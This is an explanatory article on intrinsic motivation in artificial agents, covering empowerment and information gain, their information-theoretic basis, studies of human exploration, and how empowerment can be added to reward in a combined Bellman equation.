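# How empowerment objectives combine with preferred outcomes in intrinsically motivated agents

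## Preferences, intrinsic motivation and the measures of information behind them

An intrinsically motivated agent is a robot, simulated animal or piece of software that acts at least partly on a drive computed from its own interaction with its surroundings, rather than on a reward for completing a task. Two such drives are common in the research literature: empowerment, which favours situations in which the agent's actions can make a large difference to what happens later, and information gain, which favours actions whose results will change what the agent believes. Neither drive defines a particular outcome as good, so a designer who also needs the agent to reach a charging station or win a game has to add a fixed preference among outcomes and decide how to combine it with the drive.

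### What "intrinsic" means

The idea of intrinsic motivation came from animal psychology. In the mid-twentieth century, the dominant theory held that animals act to correct physiological imbalances such as hunger, but some monkeys' behavior did not fit it. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots* (Baldassarre, Stafford and colleagues, 2014) traces the term "intrinsic motivation" to a 1950 study by Harlow and co-workers, in which rhesus monkeys worked at mechanical puzzles for long stretches without any reward. The researchers proposed a "manipulation drive" to explain this. In another experiment, monkeys learned to perform an action just to open a window and watch other monkeys.

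Computer scientists usually quote the definition of the psychologists Ryan and Deci, in which an activity is intrinsically motivated when a person does it for the satisfaction of doing it, and extrinsically motivated when they do it for "some separable consequence". This distinction is easy to confuse with the one between internal and external causes. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, separate the two with the example of a child doing homework. A child who works to avoid being punished by their parents has an external, extrinsic motive. A child who works because good marks will lead to their dream job has an internal motive, but it is still extrinsic because the homework is a means to something else. Only a child who enjoys the problems themselves is intrinsically motivated. Self-Determination Theory's *Intrinsic Motivation*, a page on the website of the research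 programme that grew out of Ryan and Deci's work, likewise classes pride and shame as internal but extrinsic, and describes most real motivation as a mixture.

Engineers cannot measure whether a robot enjoys an activity, so the definition has to be restated for robots. Oudeyer and Kaplan also worry that the test of "for its own sake" can be circular. They draw on the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who in the 1960s tied curiosity to properties such as novelty, surprise and ambiguity, all of which come from comparing pieces of information. They call a drive intrinsic if it depends on the mathematical structure of what the agent senses and does, regardless of what the signals stand for. A drive to seek surprising situations meets this criterion, but a drive to seek food or water does not, even if the robot computes it internally, because it depends on a particular signal meaning "food" or "water".

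Work on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, has mostly kept this distinction. There, the extrinsic reward is a function that an expert writes for a particular task. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) says that extrinsic motivation assumes an expert or a need that supervises learning, while intrinsic motivation assumes that the agent learns on its own. An intrinsic reward can also use more information than an extrinsic one. According to *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), its formula may include the agent's internal representations and learned model of the world, as well as the state, the action and the next state. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*,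 add that a good formula should be independent of any task, computable from the agent's own sensors and world model, and transferable to a different body without retuning.

Kiefer (2025), however, allows in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that even a fixed preference for certain observations is a kind of intrinsic motivation, because it is built into the agent and not learned. Kiefer concedes that in simulations it works much like an ordinary reward. Under Oudeyer and Kaplan's criterion, such a preference is extrinsic. Their distinction is more useful for asking how two motives combine, since both would be called intrinsic in Kiefer's broader usage.

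### Agents, policies and return

The standard description of an agent's situation is a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action *a* in a state *s*, and the world moves to a next state *s′* with a probability that depends only on *s* and *a*. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Active inference is a theory in which perception and action both minimise free energy (roughly, prediction error) under the agent's model of the world. In active inference, "policy" instead means a fixed sequence of actions. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) avoids the clash by calling this an action sequence, which can also be called a plan.

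If each step brings a reward *r*, the agent's return is the sum of the rewards still to come. Where the process has no fixed end that sum could grow without limit, so the usual practice is to discount it:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts about 35% as much. The conventional aim in reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return. When the process ends after a known number of steps, discounting is unnecessary and γ can be 1.

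Often the agent cannot see the state *s*. It receives an observation *o*, such as a camera image, that gives incomplete information about *s*, so it has to keep a probability distribution over the states it might be in. This is a partially observable Markov decision process. Textbook definitions include a reward function. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, leave it out because active inference specifies the agent's targets in another way, and they note that it can be added back by treating the reward as another observation.

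### Three ways to write down a preference

A reward function, or utility function *u*, gives every outcome a number. It can represent one outcome as slightly better than a second and far better than a third. For an agent that maximises expected return, only the relative sizes of the differences matter, so doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

A goal set is cruder because it only divides outcomes into successes and failures. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, describe the usual implementation, a reward of 1 in the goal state and 0 everywhere else. They also describe agents that take the goal as an extra input, so one policy can serve many goals. With the 0-or-1 reward, an agent that has never reached the goal has nothing to learn from, because it receives 0 for everything it does.

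Active inference uses the third form, a preference distribution. This is a probability distribution over outcomes (or over states) that gives higher probability to what the designer wants the agent to bring about. It looks odd at first, since a probability normally describes what will happen and this one describes a target, but the conversion from utilities is simple:

P(o) ∝ exp(u(o) / temperature)

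The symbol ∝ means that one divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. If one of four outcomes has utility 1 and the others have utility 0, the preference distribution at temperature 1 gives the first outcome probability 0.475 and each of the others 0.175. The first outcome's probability rises to 0.948 at temperature 0.25 and falls to 0.269 at temperature 10, close to the 0.25 of a uniform distribution. Da Costa and colleagues write the same formula with the inverse of the temperature, β, and show that as β grows without limit, the distribution spreads evenly over the best outcomes and gives the rest zero probability. A goal set is therefore the zero-temperature limit of a preference distribution.

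The temperature makes this form different from a reward function. Doubling all the utilities has the same effect as halving the temperature, so the scale of the utilities changes the target, whereas it makes no difference to an agent that maximises return. The two kinds of agent can also differ in what counts as doing well. *Active inference* (2019), which compares the theory with reinforcement learning, accepts that a reward can be read as the logarithm of a preference, but argues that staying consistent with a distribution differs from maximising reward. With the numbers above, an agent that matched its preference distribution exactly at temperature 1 would bring about the first outcome a little less than half the time, while a reward maximiser would bring it about every time it could.

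Torresan and colleagues observe that the literature has paid hardly any attention to how to choose this distribution. They vary whether the preference is hard, with nearly all the probability on a single state, or soft, with the probability spread over several. They also vary whether the distribution stays fixed or changes from step to step to specify a sequence of intermediate goals.

### Entropy, mutual information, capacity and divergence

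These intrinsic drives are built from a few quantities in information theory. *CS5275 Lecture 8*, a set of course notes (Scarlett, 2025), starts from the assumption that how much one learns from an event depends only on how probable it was, regardless of its importance. An event of probability *p* carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so a certain event carries none and a one-in-four event carries 2 bits. Oudeyer and Kaplan's criterion requires this indifference to importance. Swapping the labels "food" and "poison" on two outcomes doesn't change the value of any quantity in this family.

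Entropy is the average information in a random variable, or equivalently the average uncertainty before anyone looks:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits. Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known.

Mutual information is how many bits knowing one variable tells, on average, about another:

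I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

If someone sends a 0 or a 1 with equal probability down a line that flips one bit in ten at random, the received bit has 1 bit of entropy, of which 0.47 is due to the flipping. The mutual information between the sent and received bits is therefore 0.53 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

How much passes down the line depends on how the sender uses it. If only one bit in ten of those sent is a 1, the mutual information on the same line falls to 0.21 bits; if the sender only ever sends 0, it is zero. Channel capacity removes this dependence. It is the largest mutual information that any choice of input distribution can achieve, with the behaviour of the line itself held fixed:

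C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

For this line, an even mix of 0s and 1s is best, and the capacity is 0.53 bits. Capacity measures how much a sender could transmit, regardless of what it actually sends. Empowerment shares this property because it is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later states or observations.

The last measure compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from Q is

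D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x))

The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. If P is the nine-in-ten coin and Q the fair one, it is 0.53 bits. Swapping P and Q gives 0.74 bits. This asymmetry is one reason Scarlett gives for not treating the divergence as a true distance. The divergence is infinite if any outcome possible under P has zero probability under Q. A preference distribution that ruled out some outcomes would therefore give the same infinite penalty to every plan with any chance of producing one of them.

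Before the bit arrives, the receiver's belief about what was sent is 50:50. Afterwards it is 90:10 in favour of one value, and the divergence of the new belief from the old is 0.53 bits whichever value is favoured. The figure of 0.53 has now appeared twice because mutual information is the average of these divergences. Kiefer writes it in general as the expected divergence between a distribution after one learns something and the same distribution before. Information gain, the other drive, is this expected change applied to the agent's beliefs about the world.

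Many formulas in the literature use natural logarithms, which give information in nats rather than bits (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). This only changes the units when information is used alone. But if a designer adds information to a reward, switching units also changes how much the information counts relative to the reward, unless the designer rescales its weight to match.

### The question, and four rooms to try it in

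Combining the two kinds of motive can help when external rewards are rare. Aubret and colleagues give the example of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player earns a reward only after a long series of particular moves, and an agent that explores at random practically never finds one. A drive that needs no reward can give such an agent something to pursue in the meantime. However, Baldassarre and colleagues describe a study in which Zahedi and co-workers combined external rewards with a drive for predictive information, the mutual information between past and future sensor readings. Zahedi and co-workers recommended the combination only for hard tasks, where it sped up learning but worsened final performance.

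An agent may have both an intrinsic drive that does not depend on the content of outcomes and a preference that concerns only that content. In people, rewards can change intrinsic motivation itself by supporting or thwarting a person's sense of autonomy and competence. In an artificial agent, the formula for the drive stays as the designer wrote it, so the result depends on the rule that combines the drive with the preference. The rule hardly matters when both favor the same action, but when they favor different actions, it determines what the agent does.

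A small example can illustrate both cases. An agent enters one of four rooms and presses one of the four buttons there. The button leads to one of four outcomes, numbered 1 to 4. Outcome 1 has utility 1 and the other three have utility 0.

| Room | What happens there |
|---|---|
| Cell | Every button gives outcome 1. |
| Hall | Button 1 gives outcome 1, button 2 gives outcome 2, and likewise for 3 and 4. |
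| Noisy room | Every button gives one of the four outcomes at random, each with probability 1/4. |
| Sign room | Every button gives outcome 4. A sign on the wall settles a yes-or-no fact that the agent had held at even odds. |

The agent knows these rules before it picks a room. The only other thing it could learn is the fact on the sign, and in a single round that fact doesn't change what any button does.

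## What empowerment rewards and what information gain rewards

Empowerment favours the hall because it is the only one of the four rooms where the agent can decide what happens. Information gain favours the sign room because it is the only one where the agent learns something new. Both drives are measures of mutual information. Empowerment is the mutual information between the agent's actions and an observation, while information gain is the mutual information between an observation and something the agent is unsure about.

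### Empowerment as the capacity of a channel

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a utility function that would suit any animal or robot without being redesigned for each one. They observed that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as social status does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. Players of the board game Othello already measured their options roughly by counting the moves open to them. But counting actions is generally too crude, because two actions may have the same effect, and one action may have different effects on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treated the link from actions to later sensor readings as a communication channel and used its capacity as their measure.

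The agent commits to a sequence of *n* actions, Aⁿ, and then reads its sensors once. If O is that reading, its *n*-step empowerment is

E = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; O)

Empowerment is zero when nothing the agent does affects what it senses. In a world without randomness, it is log₂ of the number of different observations the agent can bring about, so doubling that number adds one bit.

The agent's sensors are deliberately part of the definition of empowerment. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives any result, that control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) later describes empowerment as the options "available and visible to the organism".

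Salge and colleagues stress that the action distribution that achieves the capacity differs from the one the agent follows. An agent that maximises empowerment calculates the capacity at each state it could move to and moves to the state where it is highest. It can then stand in the hall indefinitely without pressing a button. This comparison requires a separate value for each state, which *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* calls context-dependent empowerment.

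### Two ways to read the same number

Because mutual information is symmetric, one can expand it from either end:

I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O|A)

I(A; O) = H(A) − H(A|O)

The first line is the variety of outcomes minus the noise. The second is the variety of actions minus the uncertainty about the action that remains once the outcome is known. Kiefer interprets the first as controllable variety and the second as varied action that is reliably related to what the agent observes.

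Suppose a room has two buttons. Button 1 always gives outcome 1. Button 2 gives outcome 2 half the time and outcome 1 otherwise. The capacity-achieving mix is to press button 1 with probability 0.6 and button 2 with probability 0.4. Outcome 2 then occurs one time in five, so the outcomes have 0.72 bits of entropy. Button 2's unreliability accounts for 0.40 bits of that, which leaves 0.32 bits of mutual information between button and outcome. The same figure can be calculated from the choice of button, which has 0.97 bits of entropy, of which 0.65 bits remain for someone who sees only the outcomes. Pressing button 2 more often would increase the entropy of the outcomes, but it would increase the noise by more.

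### Computing it

The standard method for finding the best mix of actions is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. It requires p(o|a), the probability of each outcome after each action, and shifts probability towards the actions with the most distinctive outcomes.

1. Start with any mix p(a) that gives every action some probability.
2. Work out how often each outcome would occur under this mix: p(o) = Σ p(a) p(o|a).
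3. For each action, compute the divergence D(a) of its own outcome distribution p(o|a) from the overall distribution p(o).
4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power D(a), rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1, and go back to step 2.

The average of the D(a), weighted by the current mix, is the mutual information for that mix, so it can't exceed the capacity. The largest D(a) can't be less than the capacity. The algorithm stops when these two bounds are close enough. In the two-button room, an even mix gives divergences of 0.42 bits for button 1 and 0.21 for button 2, so the capacity lies between their average, 0.31, and the larger value, 0.42. The first update changes the mix to 0.54 and 0.46. Further updates bring it to 0.6 and 0.4, where both divergences equal 0.32 bits and the mix stops changing.

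This takes little computation for a handful of actions, but quickly takes much more as the number of actions grows. The survival game in *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 17 actions, which gives about 1.4 million possible sequences of five actions, and the calculation has to start again in every state. For continuous systems, according to *Efficient Empowerment* (2015), the algorithm has to estimate both the overall outcome distribution and the divergences by sampling, which makes it too slow for a robot to use while it is moving.

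*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) derives a shortcut from the second reading. The method trains a model *q* to guess the action from the states before and after it, and rewards the agent with log q(a|s,s′) − log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability the policy gave to that action. The reward is high when the action was unlikely under the policy but is easy to infer from the two states. Its average can't exceed the mutual information under the current policy, which can't exceed the capacity, so the average is a lower bound on empowerment. Unlike empowerment itself, this reward depends on what the agent actually does.

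### Plans fixed in advance, and policies that react

The 2005 definition is open-loop, meaning the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions before it observes anything. In closed-loop empowerment, each action may depend on what the agent has observed so far. The difference can be large. Suppose a lamp turns red or green at random, and the agent then presses one of two buttons. If the lamp is red, the first button produces outcome 1 and the second produces outcome 2. If it is green, the outcomes are swapped. An agent that has to choose its button before the lamp comes on has no influence over the outcome, while one that sees the lamp first can bring about either outcome and so has 1 bit of empowerment.

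Reacting to the world creates a problem for ordinary mutual information, as an example of Belikov's shows. A dealer turns up cards at random and stacks them on a table, and a robot waves left for red and right for black. After ten cards, anyone can read off all ten waves from the stack, so the waves and the stack share 10 bits, although the robot has influenced nothing. The information ran from the cards to the robot. According to *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), Capdepuy dealt with this in 2011 by defining closed-loop empowerment with directed information, which counts only what actions add to the prediction of later events. The version in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) is

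E = max over reactive policies of Σₜ I(A₁,…,Aₜ; Sₜ | S₀,…,Sₜ₋₁)

Each term measures how much information the actions so far give about the next state, given all the earlier states. For the card-copying robot, every term is zero. Over T steps, the sum can't exceed T times log₂ of the number of actions. It is never smaller than the open-loop value, because a fixed action sequence is a policy that ignores the observed states, and the final state is part of the full path.

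Ji and colleagues also distinguish potential from effective empowerment. They start with a set of skills, each a policy that reacts to the current state, and pick one at random. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between the choice of skill and the states that follow, so it measures how much control that particular set of skills gives the agent. Potential empowerment is the highest mutual information any set of skills could reach from the same starting state, so it measures how good the state is. An agent in the hall that has only learned to use buttons 1 and 2 has an effective empowerment of 1 bit, while the room's potential empowerment is 2 bits. Effective empowerment is a lower bound on potential empowerment, and Ji and colleagues build their learning algorithm on this.

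### Horizon and choice of variables

Two settings are left to the designer, and both can change which state comes out best.

Empowerment depends partly on the horizon *n*, the number of steps over which it is measured. In an example of Belikov's, an agent chooses 0 or 1 twice, sees nothing after the first choice, and after the second sees whether its two choices differed. If it chooses at random each time, neither choice alone gives any information about the result, so a measure that adds up single steps gives zero. The two choices together determine the result completely, so two-step empowerment is 1 bit. A longer horizon also lets more distant obstacles affect empowerment. On a grid where the agent can stay put or move to one of four neighbouring cells, every cell with four free neighbours has a one-step empowerment of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. With two steps, an agent in the open can reach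 13 cells (3.70 bits), but an agent with a wall just beyond one of the neighbouring cells can reach only 12 (3.58 bits).

Empowerment also depends on which variables count as outcomes. Klyubin and colleagues describe an animal that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash visible to its own eyes. Selection for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, even if the flash had no use. Ji and colleagues address the same problem in Crafter, a Minecraft-like game, by counting only changes to the agent's inventory. If they had included health and hunger, the agent could have gained empowerment from being able to lower its own health. In a task with a simulated ant and a ball, they compare empowerment over all 42 variables with empowerment over the ball's position alone.

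Restricting the variables this way puts some of the designer's preferences back into a drive that is supposed to have none. The designer does not specify which inventory or ball position is good, but does decide that differences in inventory matter, but not differences in hunger.

The numerical scale of empowerment can also depend on the designer's choices. Belikov points out that if the next state is a continuous action plus some noise, empowerment grows without limit as the noise shrinks, and an agent can also raise it by making bigger movements. Designers therefore cap the range of actions or add noise to the observations. If the designer adds empowerment to a reward, the amount of added noise affects how much influence empowerment has.

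### Information gain about states and about rules

In Kiefer's notation for information gain, Q(s|π) is what the agent expects about a hidden state *s* under plan π, and Q(s|o,π) is what it would believe after also seeing observation *o*. The information gain of the plan is the average, over the observations it might bring, of

D( Q(s|o,π) ‖ Q(s|π) )

For the fact on the sign, which the agent holds at even odds, the gain is 1 bit.

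The same formula works with the parameters of the agent's model, θ, in place of *s*. A parameter is a fixed number in the rules of the world, such as the chance that a certain button lights a lamp. If the agent starts out thinking that every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely, its first press has an expected gain of 0.28 bits and its second 0.20, and the gain keeps shrinking with further presses. An agent that seeks information about parameters eventually runs out of things to learn, because what it learns about a fixed rule stays valid. It may have reason to check a hidden state again, since the state can change.

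### The four rooms, scored

| Room | Empowerment | Information gain about the fact | Outcome entropy under random pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Hall | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Noisy room | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Sign room | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The hall's empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The noisy room also has 2 bits of variety, but all of it is noise, so subtracting the noise leaves an empowerment of 0 bits. The sign reads the same whichever button the agent presses, so it adds nothing to empowerment.

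The last column shows what a drive for variety alone would reward, and its value is the same for the hall and the noisy room. None of the columns includes the agent's preference for outcome 1. The cell guarantees that outcome but scores zero on all three.

### Noise, a useless switch and an unfamiliar room

Researchers often illustrate the danger of curiosity with a television showing static. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) calls this "noisy TV" problem a classic failure of systems that seek information gain. This is true of many practical substitutes for information gain, but only partly true of information gain itself. An agent rewarded for prediction errors will watch static forever because its predictions never improve. An agent rewarded for learning about parameters will lose interest once it learns that the static is random. But if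 its model treats each new frame as a hidden state, every look resolves some uncertainty, and it will keep watching. Similarly, the information gain in the noisy room would be 2 bits per round if the unknown were the upcoming outcome rather than the fact on the sign. Empowerment is zero in all these cases unless the agent can change the channel.

Empowerment can also trap an agent beside a controllable object that has many settings but no use. A dial with 1,024 distinguishable positions gives 10 bits of empowerment, five times as much as the hall, even if nothing else in the world depends on it. Belikov compares the result to people who get hooked on computer games, and adds that a robot with a notebook could collect this kind of reward by writing down random symbols. With empowerment proper, the agent does not even have to turn the dial, only to stay where it could turn it. Information gain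 does not have this problem, because an agent that already knows how the dial works has nothing more to learn about it.

Belikov doubts that changes to the agent can solve this and suggests changing the environment instead. If every action uses energy and low energy makes the agent's movements unreliable, staying at the dial eventually lowers empowerment, so the agent has a reason to go and recharge. This works because the energy level affects what the agent can do. This approach would not steer the agent towards an outcome someone wants if that outcome makes no difference to the agent's control.

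The hardest case for empowerment is an agent that has to learn before it can control anything. Suppose the agent enters the hall without knowing how the buttons are wired, and considers all 24 ways to match four buttons to four outcomes equally likely. In its model, every button gives every outcome with probability 1/4, so it calculates an empowerment of zero, the same as for the noisy room. But information gain about the wiring starts at 2 bits for the first press.

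| Presses of different buttons so far | Information gain from the next new button | Empowerment by the agent's own model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| 1 | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| 2 | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |
| 3 | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The agent's estimate of its control rises as the information left to gain runs out. Empowerment calculated one step ahead gives the agent no reason to make the first press. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) accept this in *Empowerment*, and present empowerment as a complement to curiosity and a way to find good states once the local dynamics are known. The description of empowerment in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* also assumes that the agent fully knows how its environment works.

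Others have suggested that seeking control might drive learning, since an agent must be able to predict something to control it. Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, using small grid worlds with a single reward at the goal. The standard agent received only that reward. The novelty-seeking agent also got a bonus for observations that its model compressed poorly, and the empowerment-inspired agent got a bonus based on how much knowing its action improved the prediction of the next observation. They trained each agent ten times per world and counted the frames until it reliably succeeded. In a world of three connected rooms, the standard agent needed 6.7 million frames on average, the novelty-seeking agent 330,000 and the empowerment-inspired agent 670,000. In a world with a corridor,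 a key and two doors, the empowerment-inspired agent was fastest at 210,000 frames, while the other two needed 250,000 and 280,000. In a third world, the three agents didn't differ significantly.

These results show that a bonus related to control can help an agent explore, but the evidence is weak because both bonuses only approximate the quantities they are based on. Each agent was also learning from the reward at the goal.

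Yiu and colleagues go further and argue that an accurate causal model necessarily increases empowerment, and vice versa. The unfamiliar hall fits the claim that an accurate model increases empowerment, at least as the agent estimates it, but the sign room does not, because an agent can learn something true about the world without gaining any control.

### What people seek when they explore

Three recent studies compare these drives in people. In all three, it is hard to tell whether someone wants many options for their own sake or for a later goal, because both motives often lead to the same choice.

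Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, analysed 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time to try to create others. The game has 720 elements and no score. The players tried about 4.7 million combinations, or 158 each on average. The researchers defined an element's empowerment as the number of other elements it can help create, which is 83 for a human and one for an alien. This is a count of options rather than a channel capacity, though the two are related in a world without randomness.

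Players don't know the game's rules, so the researchers used neural networks, trained on word meanings and parts of the rules, to estimate what a player might expect from each combination. They then compared each combination a player chose with a random available alternative. Empowerment predicted choices with a regression weight of 0.38, and a bonus for rarely used elements had a weight of 0.22. A preference for recently used elements was much stronger, at 1.76, but adding it to the analysis left the effect of empowerment intact.

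A simpler explanation is that players just want combinations that work. When the researchers compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failures only with failures, the weight of empowerment fell to 0.08, which was still significant. So most of the original effect may reflect expected success. A player who wants a large collection would also make the elements that lead to many others, and the study can't separate that goal from a liking for options. Its statistical checks also couldn't fully distinguish a preference for rarely used elements from random choice.

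The most informative experiment compared two smaller versions of the game. One kept the meaningful names and pictures (97 participants), and the other had the same underlying rules but scrambled pictures and nonsense names (98 participants). Empowerment had a weight of 0.30 in the meaningful version and −0.05 in the scrambled version, where only the preference for rarely used elements still predicted choices. Like the agent in the unfamiliar hall, participants in the scrambled version had no idea what their actions would do, and they didn't behave as if they were seeking control. However, participants in both versions earned money for new elements, so the experiment didn't test purely intrinsic motivation.

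Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, recorded people playing Crafter for up to 20 minutes without being told any goals or shown a score. They analysed 24 adults and 26 children aged eight and over. For each player they calculated the entropy of the states visited, an information gain based on how often the player had already tried an action in a state, and one-step empowerment. They computed empowerment with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm from the transitions the player had experienced, and summed it over all states. Players who unlocked more achievements in the game had higher entropy and higher empowerment. Information gain showed no such link, perhaps because a player can collect a lot of it by trying actions that have no effect. Entropy rose quickly and levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily throughout.

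This is not evidence that players wanted empowerment. States that a player hasn't tried out add almost nothing to the total, so it tends to grow as someone plays well, whatever their reason for playing. In the same study, a software agent trained only on rewards for staying alive and unlocking achievements reached higher empowerment than the children, without having any drive for it. The children may also have been pursuing goals of their own. Among the ten who talked to themselves enough to analyse, those who voiced goals more often also unlocked achievements at a higher rate, with a correlation of 0.8.

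Yiu and colleagues came closest to testing people on the four rooms. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that turned a star into another star. The first made the same size of star whichever slot one used. The second made a large, medium or small star depending on the slot. The third made the three sizes at random. Yiu and colleagues call the first machine controllable but not variable. By the formula, its empowerment is zero, as in the cell, because the choice of slot makes no difference. The second machine has an empowerment of 1.58 bits, and the third has zero.

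When participants were asked which machine they would keep for work, to make new things, 75% of adults and 49% of children chose the second. When they were asked which they would keep to play with, 59% of adults chose the second, but the children split almost evenly among the machines, with 31% choosing the second. Both groups chose the random machine more often for play than for work. The work question gives people a purpose, and the second machine is the sensible choice for anyone who doesn't yet know which size they will need. The play question is a better test of intrinsic motivation, and the children's answers to it showed no preference for control. Some of them may have been attracted by variety, or by the chance of finding a pattern in the random machine, but one hypothetical choice per child isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

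In a second experiment, 66 children and 60 adults used two machines. One let them control a star's size while its brightness varied at random, and the other did the reverse. The machines offer equal empowerment if both features count, but most participants chose the one that controlled the feature they were asked to change. When asked to make things bigger, 73% of children and 80% of adults picked the size machine, and when asked to make things brighter, 71% and 88% picked the brightness machine.

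Some of the best evidence that people like control for its own sake comes from older studies of infants, which Yiu and colleagues review. Babies learned to move a mobile or switch on lights by kicking or turning their heads, and kept doing so even when they only glanced at the result. In a 1972 study by Watson, they smiled and cooed when their own actions reliably produced the effect, but not when it happened regardless of what they did. A preference for the moving mobile can't explain that difference, but pleasure in predicting the movement could, since an effect that follows one's own kick is easier to anticipate.

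## Adding empowerment to reward as a weighted sum

The simplest way to give an agent both motives is to add them in a weighted sum. The designer chooses one number, the trade-off weight, which sets how much a bit of empowerment is worth in units of preferred outcomes. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019) worked out the mathematics of such a sum in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* and tried it on simulated robots. They distinguished two ways to add empowerment to a reward. One rewards the agent for the control its behaviour actually exerts, and the other rewards it for being somewhere that control is available. The two resulting agents behave very differently in the hall.

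### Control exerted and control available

Under what can be called the behaviour bonus, the agent maximises the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ [ α R(sₜ,aₜ) + β log( p(aₜ|sₜ,sₜ₊₁) / π(aₜ|sₜ) ) ]

Here R is the reward, α and β are the weights on reward and empowerment, and π is the agent's policy. The inverse model, p, gives the probability that the agent took action *a*, given the states before and after it. The logarithm is the reward from Belikov's shortcut for estimating empowerment, with the true inverse model in place of a learned one. Its average over the agent's behaviour is the mutual information between action and next state, so an agent that always takes the same action gets no reward from this term.

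The state bonus takes two stages. The designer first trains a separate policy, π_E, on the behaviour bonus alone, with α = 0 and β = 1. The average bonus that π_E earns in a state then becomes a fixed number, E(s), attached to that state. The agent itself maximises the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ [ α R(sₜ,aₜ) + β E(sₜ) ]

The agent receives E(s) for being in state s, whichever action it takes there. In a single round, π_E is the probability distribution over actions that achieves the channel capacity, and E(s) is the state's one-step empowerment.

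Both objectives measure empowerment over a single action at each step and add up the results over time, whereas the 2005 definition measures it over a whole sequence of actions. Leibfried and colleagues argue that the sum keeps the original idea, because states from which many others can be reached still get high values. For both objectives, only the ratio β/α affects which policy is best, since doubling both weights doubles every total.

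### The combined Bellman equation

Reinforcement learning usually breaks a long-run objective into single steps with a Bellman equation. This sets the value of a state equal to the best achievable sum of what the agent gets now and the discounted value of where it ends up. For the behaviour bonus, the equation is

V(s) = max over π and q of E[ α R(s,a) + β log( q(a|s,s′) / π(a|s) ) + γ V(s′) ]

The expectation is over the agent's action and the next state, and *q* is any candidate for the inverse model. The best *q* turns out to be the true one. The best policy has the form

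π(a|s) ∝ exp( (α/β) R(s,a) + E[ log q(a|s,s′) + (γ/β) V(s′) ] )

An action is therefore more likely if it brings a high reward, if its result clearly shows which action was taken, or if it leads to a valuable state. A small β magnifies differences in reward, so the policy concentrates on the best action, while a large β flattens those differences.

This equation is harder to solve than an ordinary Bellman equation because the policy and the inverse model depend on each other. The formula for the policy contains *q*, but by Bayes' rule *q* is

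q(a|s,s′) = P(s′|s,a) π(a|s) / Σ_b P(s′|s,b) π(b|s)

where P(s′|s,a) is the probability of the next state and the sum runs over all the actions *b*. The room with two buttons from the discussion of channel capacity shows why. Button 1 always gives outcome 1, and button 2 gives outcome 1 half the time. If the agent presses both equally often, outcome 1 points to button 1 with probability 0.67. If it presses button 1 nine times in ten, the same outcome points to button 1 with probability 0.95. How well a result identifies an action depends on what else the agent might have done, so the inverse model changes whenever the policy does.

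Leibfried and colleagues solve this with two nested loops:

1. Start with a value of 0 for every state.
2. For each state, alternate between the formula for *q* and the formula for π until both settle. This is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm with reward and future value added.
3. Use the result to update the values, and go back to step 2.

They prove that if rewards are bounded, exactly one set of values satisfies the equation and the procedure converges to it. Each pass through the outer loop multiplies the largest error by γ or less. For a grid with nine actions, a largest reward of 2, a discount of 0.95 and both weights at 1, their bound guarantees values accurate to within 0.01 after 177 passes. More than one policy may achieve the optimal values. In the cell, every button gives outcome 1, so the outcome never identifies the button. The bonus is therefore zero for every mix of buttons, and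 all mixes are equally good.

Several familiar methods are special cases of this equation:

| Change to the equation | What remains |
|---|---|
| β = 0, α = 1 | Plain reward maximisation |
| α = 0, β = 1 | Pure empowerment, added up over time |
| α = 0, β = 1, and γ = 0 | One-step empowerment of the current state |
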